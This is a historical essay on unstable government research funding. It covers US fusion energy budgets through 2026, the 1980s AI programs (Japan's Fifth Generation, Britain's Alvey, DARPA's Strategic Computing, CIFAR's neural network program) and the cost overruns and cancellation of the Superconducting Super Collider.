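After the mirror line closed, the next step was a tokamak that could reach ignition. Congress refused construction money for one in 1988, citing the budget. In 1990 an advisory committee under Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, assumed that the ignition machine would go ahead and that fusion funding would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Funding did not rise as assumed, and the department cancelled the project in the early 1990s. The department's research director had meanwhile proposed moving about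 $40 million from magnetic fusion to laser fusion. Conn recalls that Congress gladly cut the magnetic fusion budget but did not increase the one for laser fusion.

### From an energy program to a science program

Short of money, the program's leaders concentrated on the tokamak. They stopped building the largest American non-tokamak experiment, at Los Alamos, and narrowed their engineering work to the needs of ITER, a planned international reactor. By 1995 they were asking Congress to support two large projects, a new tokamak at Princeton costing about $1 billion and a share of ITER, which would cost about $10 billion in total. Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, and the Republicans who won control of the House in 1994 wanted to balance the federal budget. Critics could now say that fusion research had narrowed to one design too early and that it would need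 far more money later.

A presidential panel tried to find a level of fusion funding that Congress would accept. The department's plan started at $366 million for fiscal 1996 and rose to $860 million by 2002, according to the American Institute of Physics news report *Details of PCAST Report on U.S. Fusion Energy Program* (1995). The panel doubted that this much money would be available and proposed a steady $320 million a year, which it called the least that could responsibly keep some momentum toward practical fusion. It also tried to design a program for $200 million a year and concluded that "this cannot be done".

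Congress settled on a figure between the two. AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee's Report on Restructured Program* (1996) reports that the fusion budget fell from $357.2 million in fiscal 1995 to $244.1 million in 1996, or 32 percent. Rowberg writes of a 40 percent cut, but his table shows a fall of about 34 percent, from a slightly higher starting figure. The loss reaches 40 percent only after a second year of cuts and adjusting for inflation.

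Congress had ordered the department to put more weight on science, so the department's fusion advisory committee, which Conn chaired, proposed turning away from the expensive path to a power plant. The committee concluded that at $250 million a year, TFTR would have to stop during 1997, although the machine had cost about $1 billion and was producing some of its best results. "For lack of ~$25M, we are forced to terminate this program prematurely", the committee wrote, in a passage that AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report* (1996) reprints. With $275 million, TFTR could have finished the most important experiments first. Congress gave less than $250 million for 1997, and TFTR closed that year.

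The change to a science program also changed which work the government would fund. Michael Holland, who examined the fusion budget for the White House, told a fusion meeting in 1999, in remarks Dean quotes, that the White House would judge fusion by scientific excellence, as it did high-energy physics. By that standard, work on reactor materials or fuel handling merited funding only if it helped the science. The budget office first proposed cutting all the remaining engineering work. It relented only after fusion supporters argued that the science needed some of that work, and Dean considered what was left a skeleton effort.

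### Into ITER, out of it and back

ITER began in November 1985, when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and agreed to work together on fusion. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan then designed the reactor jointly. Sharing the cost was meant to fund a machine that no country would buy alone, but it also made each partner's decision depend on the others. In 1993 a Senate committee worried that money spent on the new Princeton tokamak would be lost if other countries did not commit to ITER. By 1998 the partners had not agreed to build it, and Congress ordered the Department of Energy to leave the project once the design phase ended. Legislators doubted that the tokamak was the most promising technology and that the other partners would meet their commitments.

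The United States rejoined ITER in 2003, under President George W. Bush, and signed the construction agreement in 2006. A year later, Congress gave ITER about $11 million of the $160 million that the administration had requested for fiscal 2008, and nothing for building hardware. The United States remained a member and Congress resumed larger payments in later years, but the cut had shown the other partners that the signed agreement guaranteed little about American funding from one year to the next.

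Two domestic projects ended in the following decade, for different reasons. In May 2008 the department cancelled NCSX, a stellarator (a fusion experiment with a twisted magnetic chamber) under construction at Princeton. Its estimated cost had grown from about $100 million to about $170 million, so the decision was at least partly a judgment on the project itself. Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT, was working well when the Obama administration proposed closing it and increasing funding for ITER in the 2013 budget. Congress kept it open for a few more years. It last ran in September 2016 and set a record for plasma pressure on its final day.

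ITER's share of the program helps explain the pressure on smaller machines, because when one long commitment is so large, a cut to the total falls mostly on the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* cites an estimate by government auditors that ITER took about 30 percent of federal fusion spending from 2020 to 2023. ITER and two American research facilities together took about 70 percent.

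### Private companies and the Office of Fusion

Private investors have since become major funders. By mid-2025, fusion companies worldwide had raised almost $10 billion, according to their trade association. The largest, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, grew out of the MIT group that ran Alcator C-Mod and had raised close to $3 billion by the end of that summer. Some smaller companies have returned to designs that the government dropped, including the magnetic mirror. The worldwide total is still small beside the 1976 plan, whose path III would cost something like $60 billion to $70 billion in today's money. Investors also commit money one funding round at a time, so private capital has given projects more potential funders but not longer commitments.

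Public funding has also partly recovered. The federal fusion budget was $790 million in fiscal 2025, between half and three fifths of its 1977 peak in real terms, depending on the price index.

On November 20, 2025, the Department of Energy announced a new Office of Fusion outside its Office of Science, where the program had been for decades. Fusion Energy Base, an industry information site, sees this as a significant step toward reversing the 1996 restructuring, whose planners had hoped to preserve a base for relaunching an energy program. In June 2026 the department released a finished road map, which aims for pilot plants and commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s, according to Xinhua's *U.S. releases roadmap for fusion science, technology* (2026).

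The appropriations have not matched this ambition:

- **Fiscal 2026.** The administration asked for $744.8 million, a cut of $45.2 million that fell mainly on ITER, in the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*. Congress instead increased the total. It reduced the ITER payment to $171 million, which was still well above the request, and according to AIP it funded the department under its old structure. The Senate passed the bill on January 15, 2026, as Noll, Ross and colleagues (2026) record, three and a half months into the fiscal year.
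- **Fiscal 2027.** The administration asked for a cut of roughly $40 million, as Marshall (2026), in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, pointed out when the road map appeared. It also wanted a separate budget account for fusion. The House committee's bill would not fund that account, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. In early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a final bill, and the program was running on the continuing resolution.

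The Office of Fusion has an energy mission, but Congress has not given it its own budget account. In September 2026 Representatives Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the introduction of the American Leadership in Fusion Act. The fate of the 1980 act is a good reason not to expect much from the new one until Congress appropriates the money.

### Would more money have produced a power plant?

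The summary under the title of Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* blames a "weak-willed government" for the lack of a fusion plant and describes fusion as having been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years. Dean knew the program as well as anyone, but he was hardly neutral, because he had chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan.

He has a strong case on the schedule. The United States built only one of the four major tokamaks on path III, TFTR. The plan depended on all four, so low funding is enough to explain why there was no demonstration plant in 1998. Part of the shortage also still delays the engineering. The 1976 planners set aside $500 million for a reactor to test materials and components. In its report on the 2026 budget, Congress was still encouraging the department to start designing a large neutron source for testing materials.

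It is much less clear that the full $15.5 billion would have bought a working plant. TFTR is the best test, because Congress did pay for it. The planners expected it to start in 1981 and reach breakeven. It started at the end of 1982, and at its best in the 1990s it produced a little over 10 million watts of fusion power, roughly a quarter of the power used to heat the plasma. The main difficulty was a physical one that researchers found in the early 1980s: a tokamak plasma keeps its heat less well the harder it is heated. The planners had known that heat loss might change at higher temperatures, and they expected experiments in the late 1970s to settle the matter. By 2000 the best result from any tokamak was a Q of about 0.6, from the larger European machine.

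The other two designs in the plan fared worse. The planners thought that path III could produce a mirror power plant around 2004 and a plant based on the theta pinch or another alternative around 2007. The government closed the theta pinch line within a few years because the experiments were discouraging, and the mirror results were weak before MFTF-B was finished. In 1986 the department's Energy Research Advisory Board (ERAB, 1986) warned that even the tokamak might not prove to be the best choice for a reactor.

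Experience with other fusion programs suggests the same. The 1995 panel noted that Europe and Japan were both spending more on fusion than the United States, and neither has a fusion power plant. ITER's partners hoped in 2006 for a first plasma in 2016, and they now expect to begin research operations in 2034. ITER is an imperfect comparison because dividing the construction among many governments has also caused delays. The National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion machine at Livermore, is a better one because it had a single owner and several billion dollars. Dean wrote in 2004 that ignition was planned for around 2010, and the facility achieved it in December 2022.

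More money would most likely have produced earlier answers. Dean thinks the ignition tokamak proposed in the 1980s would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if Congress had paid for it, which is plausible but impossible to check. If the machine had failed, the country would at least have found out two or three decades sooner and could have moved its money to another design or another source of energy. Low funding still left the program exposed to a costly failure, because the government kept paying for research while putting off the decisive experiment.

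### Did outside events set the budget?

Conn instead argues that every major rise and fall in American fusion funding followed an event outside the field, usually a global one. In his view, scientific progress brought only small increases and perhaps prevented deeper cuts. Rowberg's figures can be used to check four of Conn's main cases. The amounts below are in 2000 dollars.

| Event | Effect that Conn describes | Appropriations |
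|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, October 1973 | Rapid growth | $190 million in 1974, $815 million in 1977 |
| Iranian revolution and second oil shock, 1979 | An ambitious law that nobody carried out | $785 million in 1979, $727 million in 1981 |
| Geneva summit, November 1985 | A budget that generally did well | $564 million in 1986, $464 million in 1988 |
| Republican victory, November 1994 | Deep cuts | $411 million in 1995, $246 million in 1997 |

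The first and last cases fit him well, but the embargo does not explain the whole rise. Fiscal 1974 began three months before the embargo, and appropriators were already increasing the fusion budget that summer. Funding had grown by more than half in real terms between fiscal 1971 and 1974. Soviet tokamak results, which a British team confirmed in 1969, had made the field look much more promising, and Congress was pressing for earlier proof that fusion could work. Results therefore raised the budget from a low base before oil prices raised it much further.

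The other two cases are weaker. After the second oil shock, fusion funding fell slightly in real terms, despite support from a sympathetic president and an act of Congress. Conn partly allows for this by saying that the shock also brought high inflation and a new president. But he is wrong about the years after the Geneva summit. Although the summit gave fusion a new international project, the program's total funding fell by 18 percent in two years.

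Conn also places the collapse in oil prices too early, in 1983. The steepest fall came in early 1986, after Congress had already settled a much smaller fusion budget for that year. By then energy had been losing urgency for some time, and officials openly tied fusion's pace to the urgency of the energy problem. The Department of Energy (1985) stated that its program plan reflected "the present conditions of the energy situation". A slow loss of interest fits the 1980s better than any single event. Conn's method also has a general problem, because crises are so common that a historian can find one shortly before almost any change in a budget.

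His narrower claim, that good results alone do not produce large and lasting funding increases, holds up better. TFTR produced its record power in 1994, and the deepest cut in the program's history came the next year. Results mattered more in deciding which projects lost funding when money was short. Mirrors and theta pinches closed while tokamaks with better data survived, although good data did not save TFTR.

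Laser fusion provides Conn's most persuasive evidence. It had a separate budget because the government valued it mainly for nuclear weapons research. From the mid-1980s, its scientists asked for a laser large enough to reach ignition, and defense officials kept refusing. In 1992, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground. Weapons designers who had opposed the laser because they preferred to spend the money on tests now wanted it to check that the weapons still worked. Spending on laser fusion rose from about $200 million a year to more than $500 million by 1999, while magnetic fusion lost over a third of its budget. Conn reports good scientific results in both fields during these years, so differences in results probably don't explain the difference in funding.

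Conn concluded that a research program should keep a balanced set of projects and have designs ready for the next opportunity. That worked for the laser scientists, who had had a proposal ready for years when the tests stopped. The advice is harder to follow in a shrinking program. Magnetic fusion had its own ignition studies in the early 1990s, but budget cuts ended them, at least officially, before an opportunity came.

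## The rise and fall of government AI programs, 1982 to 1993

A Japanese announcement prompted new funding for AI. In 1982 Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build knowledge-processing computers for the 1990s, according to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace much of the motive to a wish for machine translation. The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Howe says that Edinburgh's version of Prolog, written in the lean years after the Lighthill report, strongly influenced the project.

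Japan spent a little over ¥50 billion (about $400 million) on the project over ten years. The project's researchers built parallel computers for logic programs, but few people outside it used them. Roland and Shiman think that the project strengthened Japan's computing infrastructure, but that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the same decade.

The project's largest effect was probably abroad. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, was the best-known promoter of expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosing blood infections. He also co-founded three companies in the field. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and he called for a national effort on the scale of the space shuttle. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications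 of the ACM) that fear of Japan led to public funding in the 1980s, as fear of the Soviet Union had earlier.

### Alvey and the missing successor

Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey program, which *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) describes as a five-year, £350 million effort. The government contributed about £200 million and companies the rest. According to a minister in Hansard (1988), the public money came from the trade department, the defence ministry and the research council that had commissioned the Lighthill report. Universities and companies worked together on research they could share before the companies built competing products. AI, by then called "knowledge-based systems", was only one of four parts, alongside software engineering, chip design and communication between people and machines.

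At Edinburgh, Alvey restored academic posts and paid for a five-year project on speech recognition, as well as work on unmanned vehicles, robot assembly and a design system for mechanical engineers. Researchers later adapted the design system to drug design. In the same years, Howe's department started a master's course that eventually produced 40 to 50 graduates a year, and set up an institute that sold technical help to companies and covered its own costs. The university therefore had other income from AI when Alvey ended.

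The government did not cancel Alvey, but for most of the program's five years its researchers could not plan beyond the known end date because they did not know what would follow. In October 1985, a minister told Parliament that researchers were still forming their views on the need for further work (Hansard, 1985). An official committee later asked for $1.5 billion, with $800 million for research and $700 million for applications (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*). In October 1987, eight months before the program was due to end, the same minister was still considering the committee's advice as part of a wider review (Hansard, *Alvey Programme*). The government never funded a successor on the scale the committee had requested.

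### Strategic Computing and its schedule

The American program was larger and lasted longer. On October 28, 1983, DARPA published its plan, *Strategic Computing*, which promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Most of what historians know about the program comes from a book by Roland and Shiman, which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding before they finished. The commission gave them unusual access to the people involved, and the loss of funding left them little reason to flatter those people.

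Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, designed the program as a pyramid. Better chips and shared facilities at the bottom would support faster parallel computers, which do many calculations at once. Those computers would run AI software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning, and the software would make intelligent machines possible. Kahn wanted to fund this base broadly and see what it produced. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would not pay for that. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Cooper sold the program largely by naming specific military products, which Kahn thought it foolish to predict.

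The final plan contained both ideas. It had three demonstration systems: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a planning system for naval commanders. Each had dated milestones, and the components had to mature in time to meet them. The expert-system software, for instance, was supposed to handle 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 of them every second.

This kind of schedule is fragile because one late component can delay the whole system. If a vehicle needs five new components, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Roland and Shiman cite estimates that as many as 85 percent of DARPA's projects fail. An agency can tolerate that failure rate when its projects are independent, but not when they depend on one another.

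The demonstration contractors also had to start work at the same time as the researchers whose results they were supposed to use. To fix this, Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI projects, proposed in 1985 that one contractor in each area, such as vision or speech, assemble the other groups' components into a working system and give the demonstration teams a new version about every two years. His colleagues followed parts of the scheme, but DARPA never formally adopted it. Ohlander, Kahn and Cooper all left in 1985, and by 1987 all six officers who had staffed Kahn's office in the early summer of 1983 were gone. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts in ten years to impose a management scheme on the program, which evidently lost its continuity even while it was still being funded.

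### The three demonstrations

Martin Marietta, a defense contractor, built the Autonomous Land Vehicle near Denver. In the summer of 1987, a team from Hughes used it to make the first cross-country drive in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own route. The vehicle used a digital map and its sensors to get around gullies, bushes and rocks. That November, the vehicle averaged 14 kilometers an hour on a road, 4 more than the target, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 kilometers an hour.

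The day after this success, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's engineers but said they spent much of their effort "shopping" for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it, and running it would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The army had no requirement for a robot vehicle either. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. Carnegie Mellon's experimental van, Navlab, survived. It had begun as a research vehicle with no demonstrations to pass, and its successors were still running when Roland and Shiman published their book.

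The Pilot's Associate also ran into trouble after a success. Two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell, won contracts in 1986 and paid half of the costs. Lockheed's system did very well in a demonstration in March 1988. Shortly afterwards, DARPA told the air force to stop experimenting and produce something that could go into an existing aircraft. A presidential commission had recommended that DARPA build more prototypes for actual use, and Congress wanted results. Lockheed's engineers switched to a more conservative design. Both contractors stayed on the project, but they were no longer allowed to take the risks it had been started to take. Officials called the final demonstration in 1992 a success, but Captain Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. No such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

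Battle management worked best. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system that tracked the readiness of ships did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours. The navy used it routinely by 1987. The task suited the technology because it was narrow and naval staff already knew the rules. The navy also ran the test bed itself and could ask for changes during the work.

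### A budget cut that had nothing to do with AI

Strategic Computing never received the steady budget in its plan. Roland and Shiman give these figures:

| Fiscal year | Planned | Available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

Over the four years, the program received about three quarters of its planned funding. Part of the 1985 shortfall occurred because DARPA moved some chip research to the new missile defense program. The 1986 cut resulted from the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, signed by President Reagan in December 1985, which required automatic cuts across the federal budget to reduce the deficit. Reagan exempted military pay and missile defense, so the rest of the Defense Department had to cut more. DARPA's leaders then protected weapons projects at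 the expense of research. Between January and July 1986, the agency's computing budget fell by 31 percent.

These cuts were funding volatility in the strict sense, because no result in AI or computing had caused them. Their pattern only partly supports the insiders who blame them for the program's disappointments. Funding for parallel computers fell from almost $40 million to less than $25 million in 1986, yet that part of the program later had the most visible success. AI software, which lost only about 8 percent of its funding (from $21.5 million to $19.8 million), fell furthest short of its goals.

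Two things complicate this comparison. First, Stephen Squires, who managed the parallel computers, found another funder in the missile defense office. It gave him $15.2 million in fiscal 1987 and a total of $209.2 million by 1992, in return for his help with its own computing. Second, a cut in hardware also held back AI work, because some demonstration teams never got the parallel machines they had expected to run it on.

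### Jacob Schwartz and the AI cuts

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the fall of 1987. He accepted that AI was possible in principle but thought the existing methods would not achieve it. He thought DARPA was struggling toward a goal it had chosen in advance, and he wanted it to wait for a promising technology instead, as a surfer waits for a good wave. In 1987, he thought that technology was parallel computing.

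He made AI contractors justify their funding in person, in some cases in fifteen minutes or less. The office's combined budget for AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. But he increased funding for speech recognition and Navlab, and started a small program on neural networks.

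In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Schwartz argued that expert systems worked through clever programming for each task and not through any general principle, and his judgment has held up well. DARPA had paid two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general-purpose expert system that others could fill with their own rules. Neither had succeeded when its money ran out. Roland and Shiman report that the software could not combine all the promised capabilities, and IntelliCorp's research leader had left in October 1987, looking for steadier funding. The program's results therefore explain much of this cut, unlike the one in 1986. But one official's opinion still determined what happened to a ten-year program in its fifth year, and a different appointee might have kept the AI groups going. Schwartz's superior, Craig Fields, first pressed him for deeper cuts and later restored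 much of the basic AI money for 1991.

National Research Council figures show no collapse in total federal spending on AI, which rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, the last year in the series. But the amounts listed for Strategic Computing are close to the program's whole budget, so they seem to include spending on chips and parallel computers. Without Strategic Computing, federal AI spending rose from $57 million in 1984 to $165 million in 1987, then slipped to $159 million in 1988. Later figures suggest that at least part of DARPA's support for AI declined, since its annual basic research budget for information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

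### Why the Lisp machine companies failed

The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987, according to Wikipedia, before Schwartz's cuts could have had much effect. Lisp, the main American programming language for AI, ran slowly on ordinary machines, so companies, two of them from MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. Then general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others became powerful enough to do the same work for less.

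Expert-system software was also expensive to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation had the most famous success, a pair of systems that worked out which parts a customer's computer order required. The company said they saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, Haigh points out, and customers who had hoped to replace scarce experts had to hire new ones.

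The commercial and government declines were still connected. DARPA had bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning away from them, and Schwartz arrived when AI companies were already disappointing their investors. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* argues more generally that commercial hopes drive AI booms, but that the busts reduce research funding as well. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale had described a worst case, which he thought unlikely. Strategic Computing, the Fifth Generation and the start-ups would all fail within five years, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI. Separate funders on three continents had all funded similar methods, so one set of technical disappointments could discourage them together.

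### A program that disappeared without a cancellation

By 1989 Squires had written a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, but DARPA never released it. The agency published no annual report on the program after 1988, and in March 1990 Fields, by then DARPA's director, did not mention the program by name in his budget testimony. Congress and the White House had become interested in high-performance computing, which promised much more money. Squires's parallel computers became part of that effort, and the goal changed from machine intelligence to scientific problems such as weather prediction. Strategic Computing formally ended on June 30, 1993.

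DARPA gave up the program's main goal about halfway through, but the program still lasted its planned ten years. DARPA's accounts put its total cost at $1,000,417,775.68, almost exactly the planned billion dollars. By duration and spending alone, it is one of the steadiest programs on record.

Some of the results lasted. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. Every year, DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards tested competing systems on the same material. Outside groups such as AT&T and Cambridge University joined in, and the best techniques spread quickly. DARPA estimated that by the fall of 1988 the program had helped students earn about 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees. These graduates could take their skills to other work when the funding changed.

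The American military used DART, a program for planning the movement of troops and supplies, in the Gulf War of 1991. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the war justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. DARPA later said that DART had repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in the field. Roland and Shiman give no calculation of the savings, and an agency defending its budget has a reason to overestimate them. It is safer to conclude that DART was useful, and that it succeeded at planning, where expert systems had already worked for the navy.

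Roland and Shiman doubt that better management would have saved the original goal, because managers cannot schedule when to connect components that do not exist yet. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, similarly suggests that many of the program's aims were premature. Steadier funding might have produced better demonstrations, but probably not the general machine intelligence that Kahn wanted.

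### Who paid for neural networks

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units, so nobody has to write rules for it. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularized a method for training networks with several layers, but most AI researchers preferred rules and symbols. One leading textbook from 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

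A university, a charity-like institute and a telephone company kept the work going, and they had little reason to withdraw their support at the same time. Hinton has told CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because the institute offered him a fellowship that let him do research alongside his teaching at the University of Toronto. Yann LeCun spent a year with him and joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, in 1988. There he trained networks to read handwriting, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts.

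In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a program on how brains and machines learn. The program aimed to use insights about the brain to build computers that learn in similar ways (CIFAR, 2024), and it set no date for a product. CIFAR committed about $10 million over ten years, or roughly $1 million a year, which was around one percent of Strategic Computing's annual spending. Hinton led the program for its first ten years. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, so each decision covered four to six years. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for 2018, and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

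The case shows that a small, steady grant can help keep a group working together on an unpopular idea until the idea succeeds. It is weaker evidence that the grant caused the success. The program began 17 years after Hinton moved to Toronto, so it cannot explain how neural network research survived the 1990s. Other institutions also paid for its members' salaries and laboratories, so the full cost of the research was far more than $1 million a year.

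Patient funding was not enough by itself, either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton recalls that in the 1990s other machine learning methods competed with neural networks on datasets of modest size. Neural networks pulled ahead after much larger datasets and faster processors arrived, and CIFAR paid for neither. People remember the CIFAR program because it worked. A fair test of patient funding would also include small programs that backed other unpopular ideas for ten years and produced little, but those are much harder to find.

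## The Superconducting Super Collider, 1983 to 1993

CIFAR's program cost about $1 million a year, so a few committed people could keep it going. Particle physicists in the 1980s couldn't work on that scale, because each new question about matter seemed to need a bigger machine. The Superconducting Super Collider would have been the biggest. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, when crews had dug about a quarter of the main tunnel and the federal government and Texas had spent a total of about $2 billion.

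### Why physicists wanted 40 TeV

The collider was to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around an underground ring 87 kilometers long, near Waxahachie, Texas. Four smaller accelerators would each raise the protons' energy before they entered the ring. There, each proton would reach 20 trillion electron volts (TeV), so a head-on collision would involve 40 TeV, about 20 times the energy of the Tevatron at Fermilab, near Chicago. About 8,300 magnets would bend the beams and another 1,700 would keep them narrow. The magnets had to be superconducting so that, at temperatures near absolute zero, they could carry current without resistance and produce strong fields at an affordable cost.

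Physicists wanted such high energy because of a gap in the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces. The theory unites electromagnetism with the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. But the particles that carry the weak force (the W and the Z) are heavy, while the photon, which carries electromagnetism, has no mass. The usual explanation required another particle, the Higgs boson, whose mass the theory did not predict. Sheldon Glashow, who had helped to create the theory, and Leon Lederman, Fermilab's director, argued in *The SSC* (1985) that something new had to appear at or below a mass of about 1 TeV, whether it was the Higgs or not.

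Protons are made of smaller particles, quarks and gluons, which share the proton's energy. In a violent collision, only one piece of each proton normally takes part. Glashow and Lederman therefore divided the collision energy by about ten to estimate the masses that a machine could explore. The same rule gives these rough figures for the alternatives:

| Machine | Collision energy | Divided by ten |
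|---|---|---|
| Isabelle, partly built at Brookhaven, New York | 0.8 TeV | 0.08 TeV |
| Dedicated Collider, proposed at Fermilab | 4 TeV | 0.4 TeV |
| Large Hadron Collider, as designed | 14 TeV | 1.4 TeV |
| Superconducting Super Collider | 40 TeV | 4 TeV |

The rule counts against the first two machines, but it does not show that physicists needed 40 TeV. A machine of 14 or 20 TeV would also have passed the 1 TeV mark, though by a smaller margin. The designers of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) also planned a beam about ten times as intense, which partly makes up for lower energy by producing rare events more often.

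Rivalry with Europe also influenced the choice. In 1983 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, discovered the W and Z particles. That July, an advisory panel to the Department of Energy unanimously recommended a very large American collider. The panel also advised against the Fermilab proposal and, by a majority, against finishing Isabelle, a smaller project already under construction (HEPAP, 1983). According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, had offered to support the larger machine if the physicists gave up Isabelle. Isabelle was cancelled as the larger project began.

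In 1984 European physicists settled on a future proton collider in a tunnel that CERN was building for another machine. An American collider of 20 TeV would have been only slightly more powerful, and members of Congress could have asked why the United States didn't join the European one. The historian Riordan (2016) concludes that the 40 TeV design energy was mainly a political choice presented as a scientific necessity. This is probably slightly too strong, because nobody knew the mass of the Higgs and a wide margin had scientific value. But when Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, suggested cutting the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, nearly all his colleagues refused. In 1990 another HEPAP panel called it "very unwise" to redesign the machine with a smaller ring.

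### How the estimate doubled

In 1987 the Department of Energy told Congress that the collider would cost $5.3 billion and be ready in 1996. The estimate was $5.9 billion by 1989 and $8.25 billion in January 1991, when the completion date moved to 1999. By the middle of 1993, government auditors were certain that the cost would exceed $11 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that one of the department's internal estimates had already come to $11.8 billion in the fall of 1990, a few months before the department gave Congress the $8.25 billion figure.

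Most of the increase after 1989 has a known cause:

| Reason | Added to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Wider magnets and related design changes | about $2 billion |
| Other revisions in January 1991 | about $0.35 billion |
| Items that the 1991 estimate left out | about $1.25 billion |
| The stretch-out proposed in 1993 | $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion |

Added to $5.9 billion, these sums give a total between $11.1 billion and $11.9 billion.

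The magnets had to change because some protons would have to circle the ring about ten million times at low energy while operators loaded the rest of the beam. A magnet's field is less even away from its center, and over so many laps small errors can push protons into the wall. After computer simulations and experience with a new German accelerator, the designers widened the opening in the main magnets from 40 to 50 millimeters. They also doubled the energy at which protons would enter the ring, from 1 to 2 TeV, so the last of the smaller accelerators had to be more powerful. According to an official 1994 chronology reproduced in RootsWeb's *Super Collider*, numerous experts thought these changes essential for reliable operation.

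Victor Rezendes, who directed energy and science audits at the General Accounting Office (GAO), listed the omitted items for a House subcommittee in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993). They included $543 million for the two large particle detectors and about $400 million for running the smaller accelerators before the main ring opened. The rest was mostly for land and services from Texas and for the department's own project office. The department had always left such costs out of its estimates for accelerators. Including them made the official figure more complete but did not make the machine more expensive.

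The government caused the last cost increase by deciding to spend more slowly. In April 1993 the Clinton administration asked for $640 million for the next fiscal year but planned only $551 million for the year after. The laboratory had already calculated that with a cap of $550 million a year, overhead and inflation would eventually absorb most of the money, and it could never finish the machine unless it changed how it built it. The administration's plan depended on much larger budgets from fiscal 1998. The slower spending accounted for between 30 and 40 percent of the cost growth since 1989, and opponents of the collider then used the higher total to argue for ending it.

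### The missing accounts

The main contractor was Universities Research Association, a nonprofit group of 79 universities that also managed Fermilab. Its contract required a cost and schedule control system, which compares the cost of each finished piece of work with its budget so that managers can spot overruns early and project the final cost. The association won the contract in January 1989 but gave the system low priority. It began training its managers on it in May 1992 and produced the first monthly report that December. Six months later, Rezendes said, the data were still too inaccurate to rely on.

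GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), published that February, reported that ordinary construction, such as tunnels and buildings, was 51 percent over budget and 19 percent behind schedule. The figures came from the department's analysis of its subcontractors' reports, which the auditors had requested. If the overrun continued at that rate, this construction, budgeted at $1.25 billion, would cost $630 million more. Department officials replied that early trends were unreliable. In September a department review committee was much more positive, according to AIP's *DOE Committee Reviews SSC Cost and Schedule* (1993). The committee found that the value of the finished work matched the money spent and that the project had met its main milestones, though large risks lay ahead.

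A working control system could have shown who was right. The contractor's books showed a net saving of $2.1 million in October 1992, but GAO found that recording the known cost increases would have turned that into a deficit of $19.9 million. The work may have been going fairly well, but the project's managers had no convincing way to show that to Congress.

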